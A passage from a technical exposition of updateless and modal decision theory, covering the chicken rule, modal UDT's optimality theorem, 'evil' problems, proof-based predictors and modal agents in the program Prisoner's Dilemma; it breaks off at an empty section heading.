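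Several people have tried to define spurious implications so that an agent could ignore them. In the discussion of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a commenter proposed rejecting P → Q if ¬P or Q has a shorter proof than the implication itself. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by altering the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. Another suggestion was to give every agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objected that the copies of an agent would have to use correlated random choices, which is unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go through the same spurious reasoning within that 95%.

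### Playing chicken

The successful remedies leave the definition of "spurious" aside and make sure that the agent does not act on a harmful proof. In the 5-and-10 problem, the false payoff for the $10 follows from a proof that the agent does not take the $10. Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, suggested having the agent check for such proofs first and take any action that it provably does not take. This is the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". With the rule added, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is:

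```
Agent():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "Agent() ≠ a" then return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves "Agent() = a → World() = u"
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

If PA proved that the agent does not take a certain action, the first loop would return an action PA had ruled out, so PA would have proved something false. PA proves only true statements, so this never happens and the agent always goes on to the second loop. Although the first loop never returns an action, including it in the code prevents PA from ruling out any action.

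Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program. Action 1 is to take only the second box and action 2 is to take both. The argument has two parts:

1. PA proves that action 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that action 2 implies a payoff of $1,000. Both facts follow from the code of World alone.
2. PA proves no other payoff for either action. If it proved, for example, that action 1 implies a payoff of $42, then together with the first part it would prove that the agent does not take action 1. The chicken rule would then make a provable statement about the agent false, which is impossible.

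The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. As Slepnev confirms in a reply, PA itself cannot prove the second part, because that part is a claim that certain proofs do not exist.

We can check the result with a table. Let A1 mean that the agent one-boxes, and suppose that the first loop considers action 1 before action 2. The agent one-boxes if PA proves ¬A1, or if PA proves neither ¬A1 nor A1. This simplifies to

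A1 ↔ □¬A1 ∨ ¬□A1.

| World | □¬A1 | □A1 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

The value settles at true, so the agent one-boxes, and PA+2 is the first system in the sequence that proves that it does. The chicken rule determines the action at worlds 0 and 1, and the agent compares payoffs from world 2 on.

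An earlier version of the method limited the length of the proofs. Slepnev disliked the limit because it was an arbitrary constant that nobody could derive from the world's program. But a search without a limit could stop at a spurious proof. With an oracle and the chicken rule, the agent returns whatever action PA proves optimal, if there is one.

Benson-Tilsen is less satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule or delete it. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the natural counterpart of the rule is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal amount.

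### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule. It considers the outcomes in order of preference and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration:

```
ModalUDT():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "ModalUDT() = a → World() = o" then return a
    return the default action
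```

The older agent accepted a single provable payoff for each action, which could be spurious. Modal UDT checks every combination of action and outcome, starting with those that have the best outcome.

As a set of formulas, modal UDT takes action i if for some outcome j PA proves aᵢ → oⱼ and proves no implication that comes earlier in the search. The default action also covers the case in which every search fails. For a choice between acting (a) and not acting (¬a), with one wanted outcome o and not acting as the default, cousin_it gives the formula

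a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The agent acts if acting provably leads to o. It also acts if acting provably leads to ¬o and there is no proof that refraining leads to o, because it has then moved on to the worse outcome and checks acting before refraining. The first half of the formula, □(a → o), is Slepnev's original rule, and the second half adds the comparison with refraining.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the best outcome is $10. Suppose that modal UDT first considers taking the $5. It checks whether PA proves that taking the $5 leads to $10, which is equivalent to PA proving ¬A5. If not, it checks whether PA proves that taking the $10 leads to $10, which PA always does. The rule is therefore A5 ↔ □¬A5. Its solution is □⊥, which is false, so the agent takes the $10.

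If the agent considers the $10 first, it finds a proof immediately and takes the $10. The solution for A5 is then ⊥, so PA can prove that the agent does not take the $5. PA therefore also proves the spurious implication "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10". Fallenstein used this case to correct an earlier wording of cousin_it's post, which had claimed that modal UDT makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed, and the post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a worse result.

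To see why the corrected claim holds, suppose that PA proves both the correct outcome of action a and a spurious one. An action cannot have two outcomes, so PA proves that the agent does not take a. It therefore proves that a leads to every outcome, including the best. This means the search finds an action while it is still considering the best outcome. That action cannot be a, because then PA would have proved a falsehood when it proved that the agent does not take a. The search must instead return an action that comes before a in the fixed order and also provably leads to the best outcome. Since PA proves only truths, the agent gets that outcome despite any spurious proofs about other actions.

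Abram Demski observed in the same discussion that the search implicitly contains a chicken rule, because an action that the agent provably does not take would look as good as possible. In Newcomb's problem, the best payoff on the list is $1,001,000, which is impossible when the predictor runs the agent. PA therefore proves that one-boxing leads to this payoff exactly when it proves that the agent does not one-box, and likewise for two-boxing. The search next checks whether one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, which PA proves. If the agent considers one-boxing first, its equation is again A1 ↔ □¬A1 ∨ ¬□A1, and it one-boxes like the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

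### The optimality theorem

Modal UDT can still do badly if PA is too weak to prove what the agent's actions lead to. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a light if and only if PA is consistent, so that o ↔ a ∧ ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so pressing works, but PA cannot prove that it does. When we solve the equations, a is true at world 0, false at world 1, true at world 2, and false from world 3 on, so the agent does not press the switch and the light stays off. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 instead, it finds at once that pressing turns on the light, and it presses.

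The optimality theorem says that a stronger proof system always helps in this way, as long as the problem rewards only what the agent does. To make that condition precise, call a decision problem with formulas G₁, …, Gₙ *provably extensional* if GL proves, for every outcome j,

(a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (Gⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ) ↔ Gⱼ(b₁, …, bₘ)).

In words, the condition is that GL proves that two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The light and Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent both satisfy it. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for a proof does not, because the agents with the formulas ⊤ and ¬□⊥ both one-box, but only the first finds the million.

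In a provably extensional problem, each action i has one outcome, f(i). To find it, we replace aᵢ with ⊤ and every other action variable with ⊥ in G₁, …, Gₙ. This turns each Gⱼ into a formula Gⱼ[i] with no variables. Exactly one of G₁[i], …, Gₙ[i] is true, and its index is f(i).

By the theorem, every provably extensional problem has a true formula φ without variables such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an additional axiom. Adding this axiom means replacing each □(aᵢ → oⱼ) in the agent's formulas with □(φ → (aᵢ → oⱼ)). We can take φ to be the conjunction of the true formulas G_f(i)[i], where each formula gives the outcome of one action.

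1. Every agent takes exactly one action i and gets f(i). The best that any agent can do is therefore the best of the outcomes f(1), …, f(m). Call this outcome j\*, and let i\* be an action that leads to it.
2. PA with φ proves that if modal UDT takes action i\*, it gets outcome j\*. If it takes i\*, it takes no other action, so by extensionality the outcome is the one given by the formulas Gⱼ[i\*]. One part of φ states that this outcome is j\*.
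3. The search therefore stops at the combination of j\* and i\*, if it has not stopped before. Suppose that it stops at outcome j and action i. The agent takes action i, and PA with φ proves that this leads to outcome j. Since φ is true, PA with φ proves only truths, so the agent does get j.
4. The search runs from the best outcome down, so j is at least as good as j\*. By step 1 it cannot be better, so the agent gets the best available outcome.

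The axiom φ tells the agent the answer, but we can replace it with a consistency axiom, ¬□ᴺ⊥, which does not mention the actions. Since φ is true and has no variables, it is provable for some N in PA+N, which is PA with this consistency axiom added. Modal UDT therefore performs optimally if it searches for proofs in PA+N. Only N depends on the problem, and any larger number works too. If the problem's formulas contain k different boxed formulas, their truth values settle by world k, so N = k is always enough. In the 5-and-10 problem and in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, the formulas contain no boxes, so PA is already strong enough.

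Modal UDT does not always need to know what every action leads to. Suppose that another decision theory T takes action i in a provably extensional problem and gets outcome j. Suppose also that modal UDT's proof system proves both of these facts and has only true axioms. By extensionality, the system then proves that modal UDT would also get j if it took i. Modal UDT's search stops at this combination or an earlier one, so it does at least as well as T, even if PA and the extra axioms leave the outcomes of the other actions undecided.

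In the theorem, we fix the problem first and then choose a proof system strong enough for it. No single N works for every problem, because each version of modal UDT fails on some "evil" problem that is also provably extensional.

*Third-person counterfactuals* points out another limit to what the theorem means. Modal UDT chooses by considering what follows if it takes a certain action itself. The theorem, however, is about whether a *different agent* would have done better, not what would have happened if the same agent, with the same source code, had acted differently. The theorem can therefore be correct even if provable implication is a poor account of logical counterfactuals.

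### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

The chicken rule and searching from the best outcome down both solve the 5-and-10 problem, and the optimality theorem holds for modal agents that use either method. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any other method would work. His agents go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, record the first one they can prove the action implies, and take the action with the highest recorded payoff. Their worlds are *transparent*, meaning that whenever an action yields a payoff, PA proves that taking the action implies that payoff.

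In a transparent world, such an agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff it searches for. If it records a payoff other than the true one, PA proves two different payoffs for the action and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every payoff for the action, so the agent records the first one it searches for.

The result then depends on which payoff the agent tries first. Suppose that for every action it starts with the highest possible payoff or, if payoffs have no upper limit, with an artificial value "infinity". An action that the agent provably does not take would then receive the top score, and the agent would take such an action, which is impossible. So the agent records only true payoffs and chooses the best action. Starting with infinity has the same effect as the chicken rule, while modal UDT starts with the highest possible payoff.

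Now suppose that payoffs have no upper limit and that the agent starts with an ordinary number for at least one action. Let i be the action with the lowest starting value, and consider a world in which some other action k pays more than that value and i pays more than k. If PA proves that the agent does not take i, the agent records the low starting value for i and a higher value for k, which is either k's true payoff or its starting value. The agent therefore does not take i. (If i and k have the same starting value, we choose i to be the action that loses the tie.) By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take i, however much i pays. Every search order without the equivalent of a chicken rule thus fails in some transparent world.

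The conclusion also holds for agents that do not search through a list. Take any agent that learns about the world only by asking whether PA proves that a certain action implies a certain payoff, and that reaches a decision for every possible pattern of answers. Let b be the action it takes if PA rules out every action, in which case the answer to every question is yes. If the agent also takes b when PA rules out every action except b, then PA proves that if the agent *provably* takes b, it takes b, as with the naive agent in the 5-and-10 problem. By Löb's theorem, the agent then takes b whatever the other actions pay, and it loses money in any world where one of them pays more.

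An optimal agent must therefore respond by taking an action c that PA has ruled out. The same argument then applies when PA rules out every action except b and c, and so on until no actions are left. The agent has to play chicken against each action in turn, in an order that may depend on the payoffs of the actions it has already checked, and then take the action with the highest provable payoff. In this sense, UDT with the chicken rule is the only optimal method for transparent worlds with unlimited payoffs. Benson-Tilsen takes his result as some evidence that agents which know every consequence of their beliefs may be unable to avoid severely limiting their self-knowledge.

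The argument depends on transparency, which often fails when the world contains another agent that searches for proofs. To prove what that agent does, PA may have to prove that some of the agent's searches fail, which would mean proving PA's own consistency. This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program, because each copy can prove that the other takes the same action without knowing which action it is.

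## Problems on which modal agents must fail

The optimality theorem lets us choose the proof system after the problem. If we fix the agent first, we can always design a problem that defeats it, even if the rewards depend only on what the agent does. When the rewards also depend on what is *provable* about the agent, modal UDT can fail however strong its proof system is.

### Evil problems

The idea comes from the LessWrong contributor drnickbone, who described two such problems in words. In the first, a predictor has simulated an agent that follows some decision theory T and faces this same problem. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only box B. An agent that follows T knows that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out what the simulated agent did, take both boxes and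 get $1,001,000.

The second problem has ten boxes. The predictor simulates T many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box that T is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. T can do no better than pick at random, which wins one time in ten, while other agents take box 1 and always win. If the predictor broke ties at random, every agent would win one time in ten.

In both problems, the contents of the boxes are the same for every agent, so two agents that take the same boxes get the same payoff. Neither problem discriminates against T in the obvious way, which would be to leave the box empty whenever the agent's code is T.

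Benja Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. Let T have the formulas F₁, …, Fₘ, with at least two actions and two outcomes, and let b₁, …, bₘ state which action T takes in the problem we are about to build. The problem gives an agent the best outcome if its action differs from T's and the second-best outcome if it is the same:

G₁ = ¬((a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ))

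G₂ = (a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ)

All other outcomes have the formula ⊥. The definition looks circular, because the problem refers to T's action and T's action depends on the problem. But when T itself is the agent, its action trivially matches T's action, so G₁ becomes ⊥ and G₂ becomes ⊤. We can therefore define

bᵢ = Fᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥),

which contains no variables. (If T's formulas mention its own actions, we first use the fixed point theorem to remove them.) T behaves as it would in a world where the second-best outcome is guaranteed, and it gets that outcome. A very simple theory does better by always taking some fixed action other than T's. The problem is also provably extensional, because the variables a₁, …, aₘ occur only outside boxes.

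For example, let T be modal UDT with two actions, which it considers in order, and write b for "T takes action 1". The best outcome is impossible for T, so action 1 provably leads to it exactly if PA proves ¬b, and action 2 exactly if PA proves b. If neither proof exists, the search moves on to the second-best outcome, finds that action 1 provably leads to it, and stops. This gives

b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b,

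which is the equation for modal UDT in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent. As there, the solution is false only at world 1, so modal UDT takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

### Does the winner only think for longer?

One commenter on Fallenstein's proof called the setup a computational trick. The commenter argued that the winning agent has to think for strictly longer than T to know what T does, so its better result is no surprise. T could do equally well if someone told it what the winner chooses, so the winner is better informed rather than wiser.

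An agent that always takes action 2 computes nothing, so computing time cannot be the whole explanation. But somebody had to know that action 2 was the right one to build in, so the commenter is correct that the advantage consists of information. For agents with an oracle, the relevant limit is the strength of the proof system. In the example, PA+2 can prove b but PA and PA+1 cannot, so modal UDT with PA+2 proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and takes it.

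*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* makes the commenter's standard precise. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove the rival's action and outcome. The evil problem is consistent with this result only because modal UDT's proof system cannot prove that the rival wins. If it could, modal UDT would also get the best outcome, which the problem's construction makes impossible.

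Giving the agent the missing information turns it into a different agent, which has an evil problem of its own. When modal UDT uses PA+N, its action in its own evil problem first becomes provable in PA+(N+2). The reply therefore defends modal UDT as a method that we can supply with better axioms, but not any particular version of it.

In the discussion of drnickbone's problems, a commenter suggested another way to avoid failure, by adding a random bit to the code of each agent following T and having agents with different bits take different boxes. The simulated agent then has the same bit as the real one only half of the time. Another participant objected that agents that can prove their decisions are not linked may stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would make them a collection of CliqueBots.

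### Two universes that reward a provable action

Evil problems do not rule out that a strong enough version of modal UDT can solve any given problem. Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the next example with Marcello Herreshoff, showed that this depends on the problem being extensional, which he described as "truly one-player". In a typical extensional problem, the world runs the agent, while the agent only proves things about the world. If the world also tries to prove things about the agent, even two very simple problems can conflict.

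Let a mean that the agent takes a certain action and ¬a that it takes the only alternative, and let g be the good outcome. The two universes are

Universe 1: g ↔ □a

Universe 2: g ↔ □¬a.

An agent wins in universe 1 if PA proves that it takes action *a*, and in universe 2 if PA proves that it does not. An agent that always takes *a* will win in universe 1, and one that never takes it will win in universe 2, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

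The proof uses only world 0. Let x mean that the theory takes a in universe 1, and y that it takes a in universe 2. The theory's formula is fully modalised, and every boxed formula is true at world 0, so the formula's truth value there doesn't depend on the universe, and x and y have the same value. The theory wins in both universes only if PA proves both x and ¬y. PA proves a variable-free formula only if it is true at every world, so x would have to be true at world 0 and y false, which is impossible.

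LaVictoire states the same argument in arithmetic. The agreement at world 0 becomes the theorem □⊥ → (x ↔ y). If PA proved both x and ¬y, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which is the statement of its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

For example, if modal UDT considers a before ¬a, it takes a at every world in universe 1 and gets the reward. In universe 2, it takes a at worlds 0 and 1, and ¬a from world 2 on. It therefore does take ¬a, the action that universe 2 rewards, but it gets no reward because PA cannot prove that it takes ¬a.

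In the discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a commenter notes that LaVictoire's argument no longer works if the universes use the stronger theory PA+100, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter claims that an agent can then win in both universes by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. More generally, the commenter conjectures that with N actions and one universe rewarding each, some theory wins in all of them if and only if the predictors use PA+M with M at least N − 1.

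Chain evaluation shows that the conflict remains for every M if a decision theory learns about a universe only through its outcome formulas. A predictor that uses PA+M ignores the worlds below M, so it has nothing to check until world M+1, and g is true in both universes at worlds 0 to M. The theory therefore cannot tell the universes apart at these worlds, and it takes the same action in both at world M. But the predictors take world M into account, and they require opposite actions there.

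The commenter's agent works if the outcomes are labelled with the universe that produced them. The agent can then take action a if PA proves that the label is "universe 1", and ¬a otherwise. In universe 2 it takes a only at world 0, which PA+1 excludes, so a predictor that uses PA+1 rewards it in both universes.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In LaVictoire's universes, an agent fails because it has to do well in two situations. Modal UDT can also fail in a single familiar one. Take the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Let a mean that the agent one-boxes, so that ¬a means that it two-boxes and □a means that the second box is full.Suppose that modal UDT considers one-boxing before two-boxing and one-boxes by default. After simplification, its search asks these questions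 in order and acts on the first "yes":

1. Does PA prove ¬a? If so, one-box.
2. Does PA prove ¬a → □a? If so, two-box.
3. Does PA prove a → □a? If so, one-box.
4. Does PA prove a? If so, two-box.
5. Does PA prove ¬a → ¬□a? If so, two-box.
6. Does PA prove a → ¬□a? If so, one-box.

The first question comes from the fact that one-boxing can never pay $1,001,000, so PA proves that it does only if PA proves that the agent does not one-box. The second asks whether two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and the third whether one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The last two concern the payoffs of $1,000 and $0. (Two further checks repeat the first and fourth questions.)

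Fallenstein and Soares's program had found that modal UDT takes its default action here. Calculating the values directly from the six questions also shows why:

| World | First question answered "yes" | Action | Is the second box full? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | one-box | yes | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | two-box | yes | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | 2 | two-box | no | $1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | one-box | no | $0 |
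| 4 | none | one-box (default) | no | $0 |

Nothing changes from world 4 on. Modal UDT one-boxes, but the box is empty, so it gets nothing, while an agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000.

The agent goes wrong at world 1, where the second box is still full because the agent one-boxes at world 0, the only world below. It therefore finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and two-boxes. PA cannot prove that an agent one-boxes if the agent two-boxes at even one world, so the second box is empty from world 2 on. The agent one-boxes again at world 3, but this does not change what the predictor does.

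The details of the search affect how badly the agent does, but neither obvious change gets it the million. If two-boxing is the default, worlds 0 to 3 stay the same, and the agent then two-boxes for $1,000. If the agent considers two-boxing first at each payoff, it one-boxes because it finds a proof that one-boxing pays $0. It has no proof of what two-boxing pays, so the search stops there, even though $0 is the worst payoff on the list.

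Giving the agent a stronger proof system does not fix this, though it could in a provably extensional problem. An agent that uses PA+N one-boxes at worlds 0 to N, because all its searches succeed there. The pattern in the table then starts at world N, and the agent again ends up with $0. Using PA+M for the predictor does not help either, whatever N and M are.

A less ambitious agent succeeds. Slepnev's original rule, with a full second box as its goal, gives the equation a ↔ □(a → □a). Replacing a with ⊤ inside the outer box gives □(⊤ → □⊤), which is equivalent to ⊤. The agent provably one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, because it never checks whether two-boxing might yield $1,000 more. LaVictoire said he was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for a theory that fails on problems of this kind. Updateless decision theory was supposed to choose the policy that a predictor would reward, but modal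 UDT fails to do so when the predictor uses proofs.

### Predictors that use PA+100

An agent might avoid these failures if the predictor's proof system were much stronger than its own, since the predictor should then be able to tell what the agent does. LaVictoire made a conjecture along these lines about *escalating* modal UDT, which uses PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. Each search can then use the consistency of the systems used in earlier searches to prove that those searches failed.

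The conjecture concerns worlds whose payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+m proves about that action, where m is larger than the number of searches. In these worlds, the predictor should be correct, meaning that PA+m proves which action the agent takes, and the agent should take the action that is best if the predictor is correct.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. The agent has two actions, α and β, and considers α first. This world refutes the first part:

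```
World():
    if Agent() = α then
        if PA+100 proves "Agent() = β" then return 10
        else return 0
    else return 5
```

The agent first looks for a proof in PA+1 that α leads to 10. If it found one, it would take α, and PA+100 would have to prove the false statement that it takes β. PA+100 is sound, so the agent finds no proof that α leads to 10. The next two searches, for proofs that β leads to 10 and that α leads to 5, also fail. The fourth succeeds because β does lead to 5, so the agent takes β.

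Yet PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes β. At world 100 the axioms of PA+100 hold, but PA+100 is inconsistent there and so "proves" everything, including that the agent takes β. Action α then appears to lead to 10, and PA+1 can prove that it does, so the agent takes α. In the full table, the agent takes α at worlds 0 to 101 and β from world 102 on. PA+102 is therefore strong enough to predict the agent, but replacing PA+100 with PA+102 in the world's code would only move the switch from α to β to world 104.

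Exchanging the payoffs of 10 and 0 in the code refutes the second part. Now α yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. To show that α leads to 10, PA+1 would have to prove that PA+100 has no such proof, which would amount to proving PA+100 consistent. The agent therefore takes β again and gets 5. This time PA+100 predicts the agent correctly, but an agent that always takes α gets 10.

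The post suggests a predictor that uses PA together with all true Π₁ statements. These are statements that every number has some mechanically checkable property, such as "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA+100". Whenever a proof search fails, the predictor could then prove that it fails. But no program can list all these axioms, so the predictor would need more than a search through proofs.

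### Opponents that punish and reward

The optimality theorem does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, because the world contains an opponent that also reasons about the agent. Barasz and colleagues asked whether some agent might still be best in this game. The most demanding standard would require an agent X to do at least as well against every opponent as any other agent does. If opponents can be arbitrary programs, no X can meet this standard, because one possible opponent cooperates with every program except X.

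That opponent has to recognise X's code, which a modal agent cannot do. But modal agents can punish behaviour. Barasz and colleagues' example is *TrollBot*, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

[TrollBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(DefectBot)]

TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 points from it, while DefectBot gets only 1. To get the full 3 points, an agent has to behave perversely against other opponents. One such agent, with the formula □¬p, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. It cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, but it defects against TrollBot.

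Barasz and colleagues state the general result without proof. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. To prove it, suppose that X cooperates with a modal agent W and Y defects against W. Some PA+n decides both facts. Let Z cooperate if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, let Z cooperate if PA+n proves that its opponent defects against W. In both cases Z is a modal agent, because it refers to W as a simpler agent.

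An opponent's cooperation is worth at least 2 points and its defection at most 1, so X scores more against Z than Y does. Since X and Y were arbitrary, no modal agent does at least as well as another against all opponents, unless the two behave identically. This is stronger than saying that there is no best modal agent. Although defecting is the dominant action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, even DefectBot does not dominate CooperateBot, because it does worse against TrollBot.

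### Opponents that wait

One could dismiss TrollBot as a malicious opponent that nobody is likely to meet. *WaitFairBot* is harder to dismiss, because it wants the same thing as FairBot. For each number K there is one such agent, with the formula

[WaitFairBot_K(Z)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [Z(WaitFairBot_K)]).

WaitFairBot's first condition, that PA+K is consistent, is true, so it never actually stops WaitFairBot from cooperating. The second condition is FairBot's rule with PA+K as the proof system. WaitFairBot therefore cooperates if and only if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates.

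The extra condition is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects at all of these worlds against every opponent, just as DefectBot does. Barasz and colleagues claim that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. They only sketch a proof, but the main step follows from the tables.

Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its action against DefectBot settles, so there is a number n such that X defects against DefectBot at every world from n on. Let K be at least n. X's action at world K depends only on its opponent's actions at lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_K acts like DefectBot. So X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K. PA+K can prove that X cooperates only if X cooperates at world K, so there is no such proof, and WaitFairBot_K defects.

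A FairBot that uses PA+2 shows where the limit lies. The table gives the actions of both players when it meets WaitFairBot₁ and WaitFairBot₂.

| World | FairBot (PA+2) | WaitFairBot₁ | FairBot (PA+2) | WaitFairBot₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | C | D | C | D |
| 2 | C | C | C | D |
| 3 | C | C | D | C |
| 4 | C | C | D | D |
| 5 | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at worlds 0 to 2 because its search excludes the worlds below 2. This is long enough for WaitFairBot₁, which starts cooperating at world 2. WaitFairBot₂ doesn't start until world 3, where FairBot defects because WaitFairBot₂ defected at world 2. In general, a FairBot that uses PA+N cooperates with WaitFairBot_K only if N is greater than K.

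For any particular WaitFairBot, we can therefore find a FairBot that cooperates with it. But a player submits one program with one formula, and for any formula there is a WaitFairBot that waits longer than the formula allows. CooperateBot cooperates with every WaitFairBot, but it also cooperates with DefectBot. The theorem shows that any modal agent that reaches cooperation with every WaitFairBot must also cooperate with DefectBot.

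### What an agent can still be best at

The guarantees for modal UDT still hold for provably extensional problems, but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, where opponents reward or punish the agent for what can be proved about it.

In that game, requiring an agent to secure the highest payoff that can be guaranteed against every opponent is too weak a standard to explain why PrudentBot is a better choice, because FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot all meet it. DefectBot holds every agent to at most 1 point, so no agent can guarantee more than that, and an unexploitable agent always gets at least 1.

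Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, such as those that ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. This suggestion depends on an assumption about which opponents are common, and they have no formal way to separate natural opponents from contrived ones. They say it is an open problem to find a natural definition of optimality that is neither empty nor trivial.

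They also note that a richer language might remove some of the obstacles. A modal agent can test how its opponent acts against a few particular agents, but not against all agents at once. Their example of a rule that does cover all agents is to cooperate if some formal system proves both that the opponent is unexploitable and that it cooperates. This rule is not a modal formula, so the fixed point theorem and the tables do not apply to it directly.

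All these standards compare an agent with other agents. On its evil problem, modal UDT does worse than an agent that always takes action 2. But if modal UDT itself had taken action 2, the problem's copy of modal UDT would presumably have done so too, and the outcome would still have been second-best. Judging an agent by what would have happened if it had acted differently requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

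## Testing whether provable implications say what would have happened

The optimality theorem for modal UDT compares one agent with another. Benja Fallenstein calls this a comparison by *physical* counterfactuals, in which we replace the agent with a different one and see whether the replacement does better. Both results are ordinary facts, because each agent takes the action its own formula specifies. A *logical* counterfactual keeps the agent and its source code unchanged, but supposes that the code had returned a different action. The code already determines the action, so this supposition is mathematically false, and we can't run the program again to see what would follow from it.

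In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein writes that the logical question seems to be the one we really care about. The researchers had considered both the logical and the physical kind when the philosopher Kenny Easwaran visited them. They chose the physical kind because it looked easier, and quickly proved the first version of the theorem.

Fallenstein also distinguishes between *first-person* counterfactuals, which an agent uses when it supposes "I do X" while deciding whether to do X, and *third-person* counterfactuals, which an observer uses to ask whether the agent should have done X. Modal UDT's proof searches are first-person logical counterfactuals, in which □(a → o) stands for "if I took this action, I would get this outcome". If provable implication counts as "logical causality", an observer should also be able to use it to work out what the agent would have got by acting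 differently. We can test this on a problem where the answer seems clear.

### A problem in which the better action looks worst

Fallenstein's test case has two actions and three outcomes, numbered from best to worst. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst:

G₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁

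G₂ = a₂

G₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

The exception never applies, because PA proves only true statements. If an agent takes action 1, PA can't prove that it doesn't. So every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, and every agent that takes action 2 gets the middle one.

Suppose that modal UDT considers action 1 before action 2. After simplification, it asks these questions in order and acts on the first "yes":

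1. Does PA prove a₁ → ¬□¬a₁? If so, take action 1, which provably leads to the best outcome.
2. Does PA prove a₁? If so, take action 2. (Action 2 never gives the best outcome, so PA proves that it does only if PA rules out action 2.)
3. Does PA prove ¬a₁? If so, take action 1, by the same reasoning for the middle outcome.
4. Does PA prove that action 2 leads to the middle outcome? It always does, so take action 2.

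| World | First question answered "yes" | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | worst |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | middle |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | middle |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | middle |

Modal UDT takes action 2 and misses the best outcome. The solution for a₁ is □⊥, which is true only at world 0, where the worst outcome occurs. The implication a₁ → G₃ is therefore true at every world, and PA proves that taking action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

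What PA proves about the consequences of action 1 depends entirely on world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the agent takes action 1 only because every proof search succeeds. This is a side effect of playing chicken, which modal UDT does implicitly. An action that the agent does not really take may occur only at worlds where PA "proves" that the agent won't take it, and what happens at those worlds can be poor evidence of what the action would have led to.

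The optimality theorem does not cover this problem, because the problem is not provably extensional. Agents that take the same action get the same outcome, but GL cannot prove this. At world 1, the agents with the formulas ⊤ and ¬□⊥ both take action 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second the worst. A stronger proof system helps with this problem, since modal UDT using PA+1 takes action 1 at every world and gets the best outcome. But if the exception also refers to proofs in PA+1, the agent fails again.

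### A check that raises no alarm

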